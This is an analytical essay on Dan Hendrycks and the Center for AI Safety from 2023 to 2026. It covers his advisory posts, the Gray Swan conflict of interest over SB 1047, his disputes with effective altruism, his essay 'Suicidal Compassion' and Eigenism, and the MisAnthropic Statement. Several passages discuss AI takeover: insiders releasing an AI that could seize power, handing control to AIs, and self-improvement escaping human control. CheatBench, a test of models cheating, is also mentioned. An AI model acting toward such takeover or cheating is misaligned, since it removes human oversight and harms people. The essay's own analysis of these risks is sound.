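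His connections inside xAI also weakened. Babuschkin left in August 2025 to start a venture capital firm, and by February 2026 half of the 12 founders had gone, according to Fortune (2026). CAIS's own *AI Safety Newsletter #70* covered the departures and quoted Musk's admission that xAI "was not built right".

### Gray Swan and the audits in SB 1047

Hendrycks's most serious conflict of interest involved a different company, Gray Swan, in which he did have a financial stake. He co-founded the company, which sells tools for testing and securing AI models. It launched publicly on July 16, 2024, while the California legislature was considering SB 1047. The CAIS Action Fund was sponsoring the bill, which included testing and audit requirements.

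That week in Pirate Wires (2024), Sanjana Friedman charged that Hendrycks stood to profit from a law he had helped to write. His lobbying group had helped to draft the bill, and she described Gray Swan as an AI safety compliance company whose tools seemed well placed to supply the data that auditors would need.

Gray Swan (2024) replied on July 25 that it had no position on the bill, was not an auditing company and would not design products to meet the bill's audit requirements. It also announced that Hendrycks would divest his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. He confirmed this on X.

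The company's denial does not fully answer Friedman. A legal duty to test models would increase demand for testing tools, even if someone else did the audits. But most of the few companies the bill covered had their own testing teams, and Gray Swan said it wanted to serve developers of every size. The bill might have helped Gray Swan's sales, but probably not by much.

Hendrycks gave up a startup stake that the blogger Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, valued at about $20 million. Alexander said Hendrycks gave it away after "trolls" had tried to use it against him. The estimate is uncertain, because Alexander sympathizes with Hendrycks and shares in a newly launched startup are hard to value. If the figure is roughly right, the stake was worth more than 160 times Hendrycks's 2022 salary from CAIS. Giving it up is good evidence that he cared more about the bill than about the money.

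The critics also had a point, since $20 million would be a large conflict of interest for anyone. Hendrycks resolved the conflict about a month before the legislature voted, but only after a journalist had written about it. A careful organization would have dealt with the stake before it sponsored the bill, or at least before the company launched.

### What a one-dollar salary can answer

People who accept posts like Hendrycks's usually argue that the companies will build powerful AI anyway and will do it more safely if someone who understands the risks advises them. Opponents argue that such an adviser makes the company look more careful than it is, which can help it recruit engineers who worry about safety and persuade politicians that it needs less regulation. The adviser may also soften his criticism to keep his access.

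The most likely example of Hendrycks influencing xAI is Musk's support for SB 1047 in August 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Musk backed the bill even though it would have applied to xAI, and Hendrycks, his safety adviser, had worked on it. However, Musk had been calling for AI regulation for years, and he was suing OpenAI, which opposed the bill. He might well have backed it without any advice from Hendrycks.

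The connection also made the bill easier to attack. Two months earlier, Quach (2024), in *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts to rein*, had described the bill as backed by people connected to Musk and named Hendrycks as one of its chief supporters. His $1 salary did not address this suspicion, because Quach's story was about his connections.

The salary does rebut the charge that Hendrycks advised xAI for the money. Startups commonly pay their advisers in shares, and investors valued xAI at about $24 billion in May 2024, so a 0.01% stake would have been worth $2.4 million. Hendrycks had no shares, so he gained nothing when the company's value rose and could resign at no financial cost.

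This matters because a company can also use shares to keep people from speaking about it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune that he had given up his equity to avoid signing an agreement that would have barred him from speaking about the company. Hendrycks never faced that choice at xAI or Scale. He may still have owed them confidentiality, as advisers often do, which would have limited what he could say in public regardless of his pay.

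American universities draw a similar line between large and trivial financial interests. Under the rules for research funded by the US Public Health Service, scientists must tell their university about payments above $5,000 a year from a related private company, or about any equity in it. The university then decides whether the interest could bias the research and what to do if so. Hendrycks's pay from xAI and Scale would have fallen far below the limit, but he would have had to disclose his stake in Gray Swan. CAIS has no university above it to decide such matters, so Hendrycks decided this one himself, under pressure from the press.

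A token salary doesn't solve the problem of an adviser lending a company his credibility, and may even make it worse. An adviser who works for a dollar looks independent, so his name helps the company more than a well-paid consultant's would.

It also does not remove the temptation to go easy on a company to keep access to it. CAIS's conduct is better evidence on this than the pay. It published CheatBench even though models from xAI and Meta did badly on it. But Anthropic is the only AI company that CAIS has publicly joined others in declaring unsafe, and Hendrycks is not known to have advised Anthropic. CAIS may think Anthropic is more misleading about safety, but it would be easier to believe that the advisory posts made no difference if CAIS had been as blunt about xAI.

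### Hendrycks gives up the posts

At the DealBook Summit on November 18, 2026, the moderator, Michael Barbaro, told the audience that Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours earlier, Constantin reports. Hendrycks said he left because AI companies are too constrained to improve matters much.

Hendrycks said on the panel that the leading labs other than Google had very few people working on healthcare, in some cases one or none, because their revenue came from coding. A company that neglects a popular and potentially profitable use of AI because something else pays better now is unlikely to slow down for safety at an adviser's request.

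People with more authority inside the labs had reached similar conclusions. Kokotajlo said in 2024 that nearly half of OpenAI's governance staff had left, with people "individually giving up". In February 2026, Barrett reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within days of each other. These people worked at the companies full time, so an outside adviser could hardly have expected to achieve more.

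Hendrycks's explanation is hard to reconcile with his reasons for joining, and in it he concedes much of what his critics had said about influence. He already believed in 2023 that competition was the main danger and that governments would have to deal with it. He may have thought the posts were worth trying, since he gave up little by taking them and could always leave. But three years was a long trial, and by the summer of 2025 xAI's record had given him reason to doubt the arrangement.

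The timing suggests a further motive. On the same day, CAIS joined *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public statement against Anthropic, which competes with xAI and Meta. If Hendrycks had still been advising those companies, Anthropic could have dismissed the criticism as coming from a rival's adviser. Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who was open to the same suspicion until he left, signed the statement as the head of a new company, River AI.

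## Hendrycks and effective altruism: denial, dispute and open criticism, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, Hendrycks told Scharfenberg of the Boston Globe that he was not an advocate for the effective altruism movement, and in June 2024 he told Bloomberg that he was not a member of it.

Neither denial is strong evidence on its own. The movement has no membership list, so almost anyone can truthfully deny being a member, and after FTX's collapse the label embarrassed people who wanted politicians and professors to listen to them. The first denial was slightly risky, because Open Philanthropy was still CAIS's main donor.

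### The 2024 forum debate

After the Bloomberg interview, a user asked readers of LessWrong and the EA Forum what they thought of Hendrycks's attempts to dissociate himself from effective altruism. The user clearly doubted him and gave several reasons.

| Claim | What the record shows | What it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism has influenced him since his first year of college, and he went through the 80,000 Hours program | He credits 80,000 Hours himself | A real tie, but from his student days |
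| He worries that AI could end humanity | True | Little, because most signatories of the 2023 statement had no visible tie to the movement |
| He started an AI safety organization instead of joining a startup | True, though he later co-founded one startup and advised others | Little, because people outside the movement make similar choices |
| He took $13 million from Open Philanthropy and FTX | The two gave CAIS at least $18,985,288 | A strong tie for CAIS, a weaker one for Hendrycks himself |

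The $13 million is close to what Open Philanthropy alone gave, so the user may have left out most of FTX's money. Correcting the figure strengthens the user's case. But the list consists of help that Hendrycks accepted, a career choice and a worry that many people share. None of it shows that he accepts the movement's ethics or its way of choosing causes.

Hendrycks replied under his account name, Dan H, that he had found "the Bay Area EA Community on AI risk intellectually dissatisfying" ever since he started his doctorate. He thought its members contributed too little for how much they complained, had egos too big for their skills, and deferred to each other too much. He also thought they had tended to theorize about deep learning when they should have settled questions by experiment. He acknowledged that they had long been "the only game in town on AI risk", and he hoped that AI safety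 would outgrow effective altruism.

He also disagreed with them about ethics. He said he was not a "strong axiological longtermist", roughly someone who thinks the best option in most important decisions is the one with the best effects on the far future. He gave weight to special obligations, such as duties to family and friends, and even more weight to desert, the idea that people can deserve to do well or badly because of how they have acted. Total utilitarians value both only as a means to greater wellbeing.

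The user then asked Hendrycks whether this made him a milder kind of longtermist. It may well, since a person can care a great deal about later generations and still think other duties sometimes come first. One effective altruist told him that many people in the movement shared his low opinion of the Bay Area group. This commenter said an effective altruist does not have to be a strong longtermist, reject special obligations or live near San Francisco, and thought Hendrycks had mistaken one like-minded local group for the whole movement.

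Another commenter challenged his evidence. Hendrycks had linked his complaint about armchair reasoning to a research paper, probably *Safetywashing*. The commenter pointed out that the paper mostly exposed weak benchmarks, which Hendrycks and others who favored experiments had built. The objection is fair, since Hendrycks's own ETHICS benchmark was one of the weak ones, but he and his colleagues found the fault by measuring it.

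Others defended Hendrycks's right to reject the label. One commenter had taken money from effective altruist organizations and attended the movement's conferences without being "an EA", and so saw nothing odd in Hendrycks doing the same. The commenter conceded that Hendrycks might sometimes deny being one because it sounded better, but thought he was probably being honest. Another argued that nobody has the authority to decide who counts as an effective altruist. This commenter considered the term a social identity that a person can accept or reject, and said people often reject such identities because they dislike part of the group.

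That is a good answer to the question of what to call Hendrycks, but a weaker one for CAIS, because an organization can belong to a network through its money and staff whatever its director calls himself. The user who started the debate also made a useful point about visibility, writing that plenty of scientists work on AI safety without any connection to effective altruism, but they don't publish open letters, set up political funds or have billionaire donors, all of which was true of CAIS.

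### The label as a political attack

In 2024 opponents of SB 1047 used CAIS's connection with effective altruism against the bill. In the Pirate Wires article where he accused Hendrycks of drafting the bill, Dean Ball called Open Philanthropy "EA's money arm". He attributed Senator Wiener's trust in CAIS partly to Wiener's years of working with effective altruists on housing. Ball put Open Philanthropy's gifts to CAIS at nearly $10 million, which was also too low.

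A writer in the magazine Reason complained that lawmakers had listened to "one-sided narratives" from CAIS, which the writer described as funded by Open Philanthropy. The article named Bankman-Fried, by then a convicted fraudster, among the AI safety movement's main backers. The same writer later defined AI safety as "the fusion of Effective Altruism and pre-existing political interests to control AI". That definition ties anyone who favors AI safety laws to effective altruism. Bengio, who says he is not an effective altruist, and Musk both supported the bill.

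Voters are entitled to know who funds a bill's sponsor, and these writers had the basic facts about CAIS's money right. But who funded the supporters of a law on testing AI models doesn't affect how well the law would work.

The attacks also gave Hendrycks a practical reason to keep his distance from the movement, though his later criticism of it may also be sincere. CAIS now lobbies in Washington under a Republican administration, where lobbyists benefit from not being effective altruists.

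### "Suicidal Compassion"

In September 2026 Hendrycks extended his criticism from the community's habits to the moral theory he associates with it. His article *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) appeared in AI Frontiers, labeled "guest commentary" although he edits the magazine. It criticizes total utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest sum of wellbeing across all sentient beings. He argues that people who hold this view and work at AI companies could end up risking human extinction.

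Hendrycks starts with impartiality. A total utilitarian gives no extra weight to humans or any other species. A shrimp may feel very little, but there are so many shrimp that helping them can do as much good as helping a smaller number of people. Impartiality also applies within families. Hendrycks mentions the philanthropist Zell Kravinsky, whom the philosopher Peter Singer has praised and who said that he "would not let many children die so my kids could live". Hendrycks concedes that utilitarians can still find practical reasons for parents to put their own children first.

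If AIs become sentient, impartiality requires counting their wellbeing too. Hendrycks writes that models are beginning to behave as though they feel pleasure and pain, though he admits nobody has proved they do. Sentient AIs might get far more pleasure than people from the same electricity, and there could be far more of them. Philosophers call a being that turns resources into wellbeing this efficiently a "utility monster". Critics of utilitarianism devised the thought experiment to make the theory look absurd. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom used the friendlier name "super-beneficiary" in their paper "Sharing the World with Digital Minds". They argued that a world full of such beings would in the long run contain much more wellbeing than one full of life as we know it.

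A little algebra shows why this leads to replacement. Suppose a unit of resources produces wellbeing h when people use it and a when AIs do, and people get x out of a total of R units. Total wellbeing is then

h · x + a · (R − x) = a · R − (a − h) · x

If a is larger than h, every unit given to people lowers the total, so the best value of x is zero. This result depends on extra resources never becoming less useful to the AIs, which is what would make them utility monsters.

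Shulman and Bostrom did not go that far. They described a compromise in which the AIs get 99.99 percent of resources and people get 0.01 percent. Hendrycks compares the human share to a terrarium. He thinks the compromise still shows what utilitarians would choose if they could not have both.

His most important claim is that such people could be dangerous without wanting anyone to die. Suppose a safeguard would remove a probability p that people die out while happy AIs carry on, and that human wellbeing is a share s of the future's total. On utilitarian terms, the safeguard is worth having only if it costs less than

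p · s

of all future wellbeing. If s is 0.01 percent, a utilitarian who faces a 50 percent chance of human extinction should give up no more than 0.005 percent of future wellbeing to prevent it. Most people would give up a great deal more.

In a political example from Hendrycks, the public votes to limit AIs' power and keep people in charge of everything. A utilitarian at an AI company believes AIs would govern better and regards the vote as "lock-in", a permanent commitment to worse values. This person might then release an AI that could take over.

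Some writers close to effective altruism have come near such views. Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian who has worked at the think tank Forethought, argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs". Tom Davidson, also of Forethought, wrote that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. The second example is weak because, as Hendrycks points out, Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with a democracy.

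He also cites a distinction that researchers at Bostrom's institute at Oxford sometimes drew between "x-risk", meaning threats to all intelligent life that began on Earth, including AIs, and "hx-risk", meaning threats to humans alone. If people vanished and blissful AIs filled the universe, only the hx-risk would have come true. CAIS's 2023 statement avoided this ambiguity by using the word "extinction".

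### The "insider threat" at AI companies

The rest of Hendrycks's argument depends on who works at the companies. He writes that a large fraction of AI developers are utilitarians or lean strongly that way, but he cites no survey of their beliefs and relies on estimates by the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch. Critch thinks about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior, and about 5 percent because they think it would be fitter to survive. Both figures are Critch's guesses, and a person can believe that AI will be morally superior without being a utilitarian.

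Hendrycks also names people at Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, shared a house in 2016 with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy. A Wall Street Journal account carried by To Vima confirms that they shared a house. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Amanda Askell, who leads the team that shapes the personality of Anthropic's model Claude, was once married to William MacAskill. These ties are weak evidence, because people don't necessarily adopt the moral theories of their housemates or spouses.

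Joseph Carlsmith is a better example, though Hendrycks doesn't use him. Carlsmith, who had spoken in CAIS's 2022 summer program, left Open Philanthropy in 2025 for a job helping to design Claude's character and constitution, where an employee's ethics could plausibly affect how a model behaves. But *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes years spent investigating whether AI would be dangerous. One summary of his team's early hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad".

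Other Anthropic employees were publicly warning about extinction when the essay appeared. The researcher Jacob Coxon had just resigned over safety. According to Fortune (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, posted a similar warning. People who hoped for AIs to inherit the universe would have little reason to warn the public about extinction. Hendrycks himself allows that perhaps none of the people he names endorse extinction.

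He nevertheless calls utilitarianism's influence a severe "insider threat". In security work, the term means someone who has legitimate access and misuses it. Hendrycks applies it to people because of their moral philosophy rather than the suspicious conduct that security staff look for. He suggests that once AI can do more of its own development, the US government could block their influence inside the companies. Screening engineers for their ethical views would interfere with freedom of conscience. It would probably also fail, because people can hide what they think. Hendrycks believes that accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, already hide their views.

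His appeal to democracy is more persuasive. A small group of employees is choosing values for systems that hundreds of millions of people use, and the public has no say in the choice. That would be a problem even if all of the employees shared Hendrycks's ethics.

### Eigenism

Hendrycks wants AIs to follow something closer to common sense, and he offers his own theory, Eigenism, as a formal version of it. Under Eigenism, a person's concern for someone else's wellbeing depends on how closely the two are connected. In a simplified form, person i tries to increase

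Σⱼ cᵢⱼ · wⱼ

where wⱼ is the wellbeing of individual j, and cᵢⱼ is a number from 0 to 1 for how closely i is connected to j. If every c is 1, the formula gives total utilitarianism. If c is 1 for oneself and 0 for everyone else, it gives egoism. A father who gives his daughter a weight of 0.5 and each stranger 0.01 would help her before as many as 49 strangers in equal need.

The theory fits the special obligations that Hendrycks mentioned on the forum in 2024. It would let people show AIs some concern without giving up everything to them, since most people would have only weak connections to AIs.

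In this simple form, though, a large number of distant beings can still outweigh a few close ones. If a woman gives each AI a millionth of the weight she gives a close friend, a billion AIs together count for as much as a thousand friends. The weights also depend on whose connections they describe. An AI that applied Eigenism from its own position might give copies of itself more weight than people. Designers could cap the total weight of distant groups or make the AI use a human's weights. They would then have to choose the cap or the human, and those choices would matter more than the formula.

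### Objections on the EA Forum

The effective altruist who shared the essay on the EA Forum, in the post *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, called it "excellent" and well-informed, unlike the usual stereotypes, and urged effective altruists to have an answer ready. Commenters on the post were less impressed with the essay.

One objected that wanting AIs to flourish is a poor reason to hurry. An AI that escaped its makers' intentions would pursue whatever arbitrary goal it ended up with, which would probably benefit no one, including AIs. A utilitarian therefore needs to solve alignment first, like everyone else.

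This objection makes a large difference to the earlier calculation. Let q be the chance that AIs which had wiped out humanity would lead worthless lives. Preventing extinction is then worth

p · (q + (1 − q) · s)

of all future wellbeing. With p at 50 percent and q at only 10 percent, that comes to about 5 percent, a thousand times more than before. A utilitarian with even modest doubts about alignment has strong reasons to protect people. Hendrycks's argument works only against utilitarians who are almost certain that the AIs would be happy. His worry would therefore grow if alignment research succeeded, because success would remove the utilitarian's main reason for caution.

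Commenters also found it odd to accuse effective altruists of indifference to extinction when they work "almost obsessively" on preventing it. They said a utilitarian might want people to stay in charge because AIs might feel nothing, mostly suffer, or fail to build a good future. Hendrycks can reply that these reasons depend on present uncertainty and would disappear if the evidence changed. He would be right, but people who would change their minds on good evidence pose little threat today.

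The deepest disagreement was over impartiality. Hendrycks argues against it by showing where it leads and expecting readers to recoil. One commenter replied that impartiality would also have required slave owners to free their slaves, and they would have disliked that conclusion too. Philosophers often reject a theory because of its repugnant results, so Hendrycks's method is respectable. But people have a bad record of judging how much outsiders matter, and he doesn't explain why their instincts would be more reliable about AIs.

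Another commenter argued that Eigenism has repugnant results of its own. Many people feel closer to others of their own sex, race or nation, so a theory that weights care by closeness might excuse prejudice. Hendrycks denies that Eigenism supports racism, but the commenter reported that Hendrycks's Eigenism paper gives a family dog about 75 percent as much weight as all strangers from different cultures combined. Capping the total weight of a distant group would produce a figure like that, and the same kind of cap would stop a billion AIs from outweighing a person's friends.

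### The MisAnthropic Statement

CAIS made its own public break ten weeks later, with a company. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, it published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories make three complaints:

- Anthropic warns that recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems, could escape human control, but it is racing to get there first.
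- It uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public.
- It has weakened its safety promises and lobbied for rules that suit itself.

They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject its attempt to gain power "in the name of the greater good".

That last phrase recalls "Suicidal Compassion", and Hendrycks spoke to the press in similar terms about "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". But the statement does not mention effective altruism or utilitarianism. Connor Williams drew the connection in AI Frontiers the next day. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that the movement is too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that "humanists" should take over. The magazine has also published writers who take AI welfare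 seriously, such as the philosopher Jeff Sebo, so Hendrycks does not exclude opposing views.

CAIS described its part in the statement in two ways. In its press release that day, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), it said it had "joined" a coalition. Six days later, in *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote that CAIS had led it. The second is more accurate. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) names CAIS as the organizer, and both contact addresses on the statement's website belong to CAIS.

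### Who signed against Anthropic

More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. The website displays 92 of them, and about half work or used to work at universities. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Most are not AI researchers, and few would have special knowledge of how Anthropic tests its models.

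About 15 of the signatories displayed come from groups that campaign on AI risk. They include Nate Soares, who signed as president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. David Krueger, who had proposed the 2023 statement, also signed, as did Thomas Dietterich and Niko Kolodny, two members of Hendrycks's thesis committee, and Mark Nitzberg, the executive director of Russell's center at Berkeley.

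None of the people whose names are displayed gives Open Philanthropy or 80,000 Hours as an affiliation, whereas five Open Philanthropy employees signed the 2023 statement. Hinton, Bengio and Russell are also not among the displayed names. They may have declined or had no time, or CAIS may not have asked them.

The oddest signatory is Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. Hendrycks had quoted him in September as an example of someone who puts intelligence ahead of humanity, and in November the two signed the same statement. The founder of PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of advanced AI, also signed, as did advocates of open-source AI such as Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face. These people could hardly agree on a policy, and CAIS, as in 2023, kept the text short and did not say what anyone should do next.

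### How well the charges hold up

The facts behind the complaints are mostly sound. According to CAIS, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped its promises to pause unilaterally. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* also reports that the company weakened its safety pledge and called for an industry slowdown within the same six months. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that when Coxon resigned in September, Anthropic defended itself by citing the same policy as its guide for when to slow down.

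The complaint about lobbying is harder to assess because the signatories object to Anthropic for opposite reasons. CAIS says that Anthropic tried to weaken AI safety bills. David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, had made nearly the opposite accusation. According to 404 Media, he blamed Anthropic for a frenzy of state regulation and called its strategy "regulatory capture" based on fear. The phrase "self-serving regulation" covers both charges, so Verdon and PauseAI's founder could each have signed with a different one in mind.

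Some evidence supports CAIS's version. Anthropic bargained for the 2024 amendments that made SB 1047 harder to enforce before harm occurred. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI safety closely, examined a draft federal bill from Anthropic that leaked in October 2026. He found it stronger in some ways than the bill it was based on and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

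Whether Anthropic is "safe" depends largely on what it is compared with. CAIS was condemning a company whose Claude Opus 5.5 had done best on CheatBench, CAIS's own test. The signatories answer that all the companies are racing, but only Anthropic uses its image as the safe one to its advantage. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate, and writes that a company can be the best available and also "insufficient to meet the moment".

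The day after the statement, Soares published a longer critique, *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, under the account name So8res (2026). He did not claim to know whether it is right to build a dangerous technology on the grounds that one can do it more safely than competitors. But he argued that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to try to change the situation that forces the choice. He complained that Dario Amodei had changed the subject when a television interviewer asked him in September whether AI could kill everyone.

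Anthropic does not appear to have replied to the statement directly. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said the company had tried to create a "race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. Its share prospectus had already warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The offering still raised more than $81 billion, and the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day. Its value later fell closer to $1 trillion, but there is no sign that the statement contributed to the fall.

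The statement was part of a wider dispute. More than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the offering and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He added that many researchers he knows think it is the company most likely to get everyone killed.

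### The groups that stayed silent

Hendrycks said that other AI safety groups agreed with the criticism in private but feared for their relationships or their funding. He did not name them, so nobody can check how many there were or whether they agreed with all of it.

The claim is plausible. Many of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community and from effective altruism, so a researcher who signed might be denouncing former colleagues or a future employer. A safety group might also worry about offending donors who invested in the company. Jaan Tallinn led its first funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had made a similar complaint about other organizations in 2024.

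But the claim also suits Hendrycks, because it lets him count other groups' silence as support. Some may have stayed silent because they thought the statement unfair or didn't want to sign alongside an accelerationist. Others may have thought Anthropic was the wrong company to single out.

### Independence, rivalry or a change of view

By 2024 Hendrycks had already told effective altruists on their own forum that he disagreed with their ethics and their research habits, and he had little to gain from saying so there. His criticism in 2026 was therefore not a sudden change of mind, but he had come to see the problem as more serious. In 2024 he found the Bay Area group unsatisfying and hoped the field would outgrow it. By 2026 he was describing people with roots in the movement as a danger to humanity.

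The best evidence of CAIS's independence is that it attacked Anthropic on the eve of the company's share offering, at the risk of losing donors' support. Open Philanthropy's funding had already ended, but Tallinn, still listed as a donor in 2026, and Eric Schmidt, whose philanthropy has also supported CAIS, had both invested in Anthropic's first round. Either man may have sold his shares or agreed with the criticism, but CAIS was evidently not just repeating what its donors wanted to hear.

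Rivalry better explains why CAIS targeted Anthropic. Both claim to speak for AI safety, want to influence the same legislators and recruit from the same pool of researchers. CAIS was also accusing Anthropic of exploiting a reputation for safety, much as a LessWrong critic had accused CAIS in 2023. Until that day, Hendrycks had advised two of Anthropic's competitors.

A quarrel with Anthropic also doesn't put CAIS outside effective altruism. Well before CAIS did, people on the EA Forum criticized the company's weak governance and its secret agreements barring former employees from disparaging it. Soares and Tegmark, who signed with Hendrycks, come from groups that helped build the existential risk field and have taken money from many of the same donors. That field is divided over Anthropic, and each side includes people with ties to effective altruism.

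So far, the break with effective altruism itself is mostly Hendrycks's own. He wrote "Suicidal Compassion" and edits the magazine that published both essays. CAIS pays for the magazine but does not appear to have criticized the movement in its own name.
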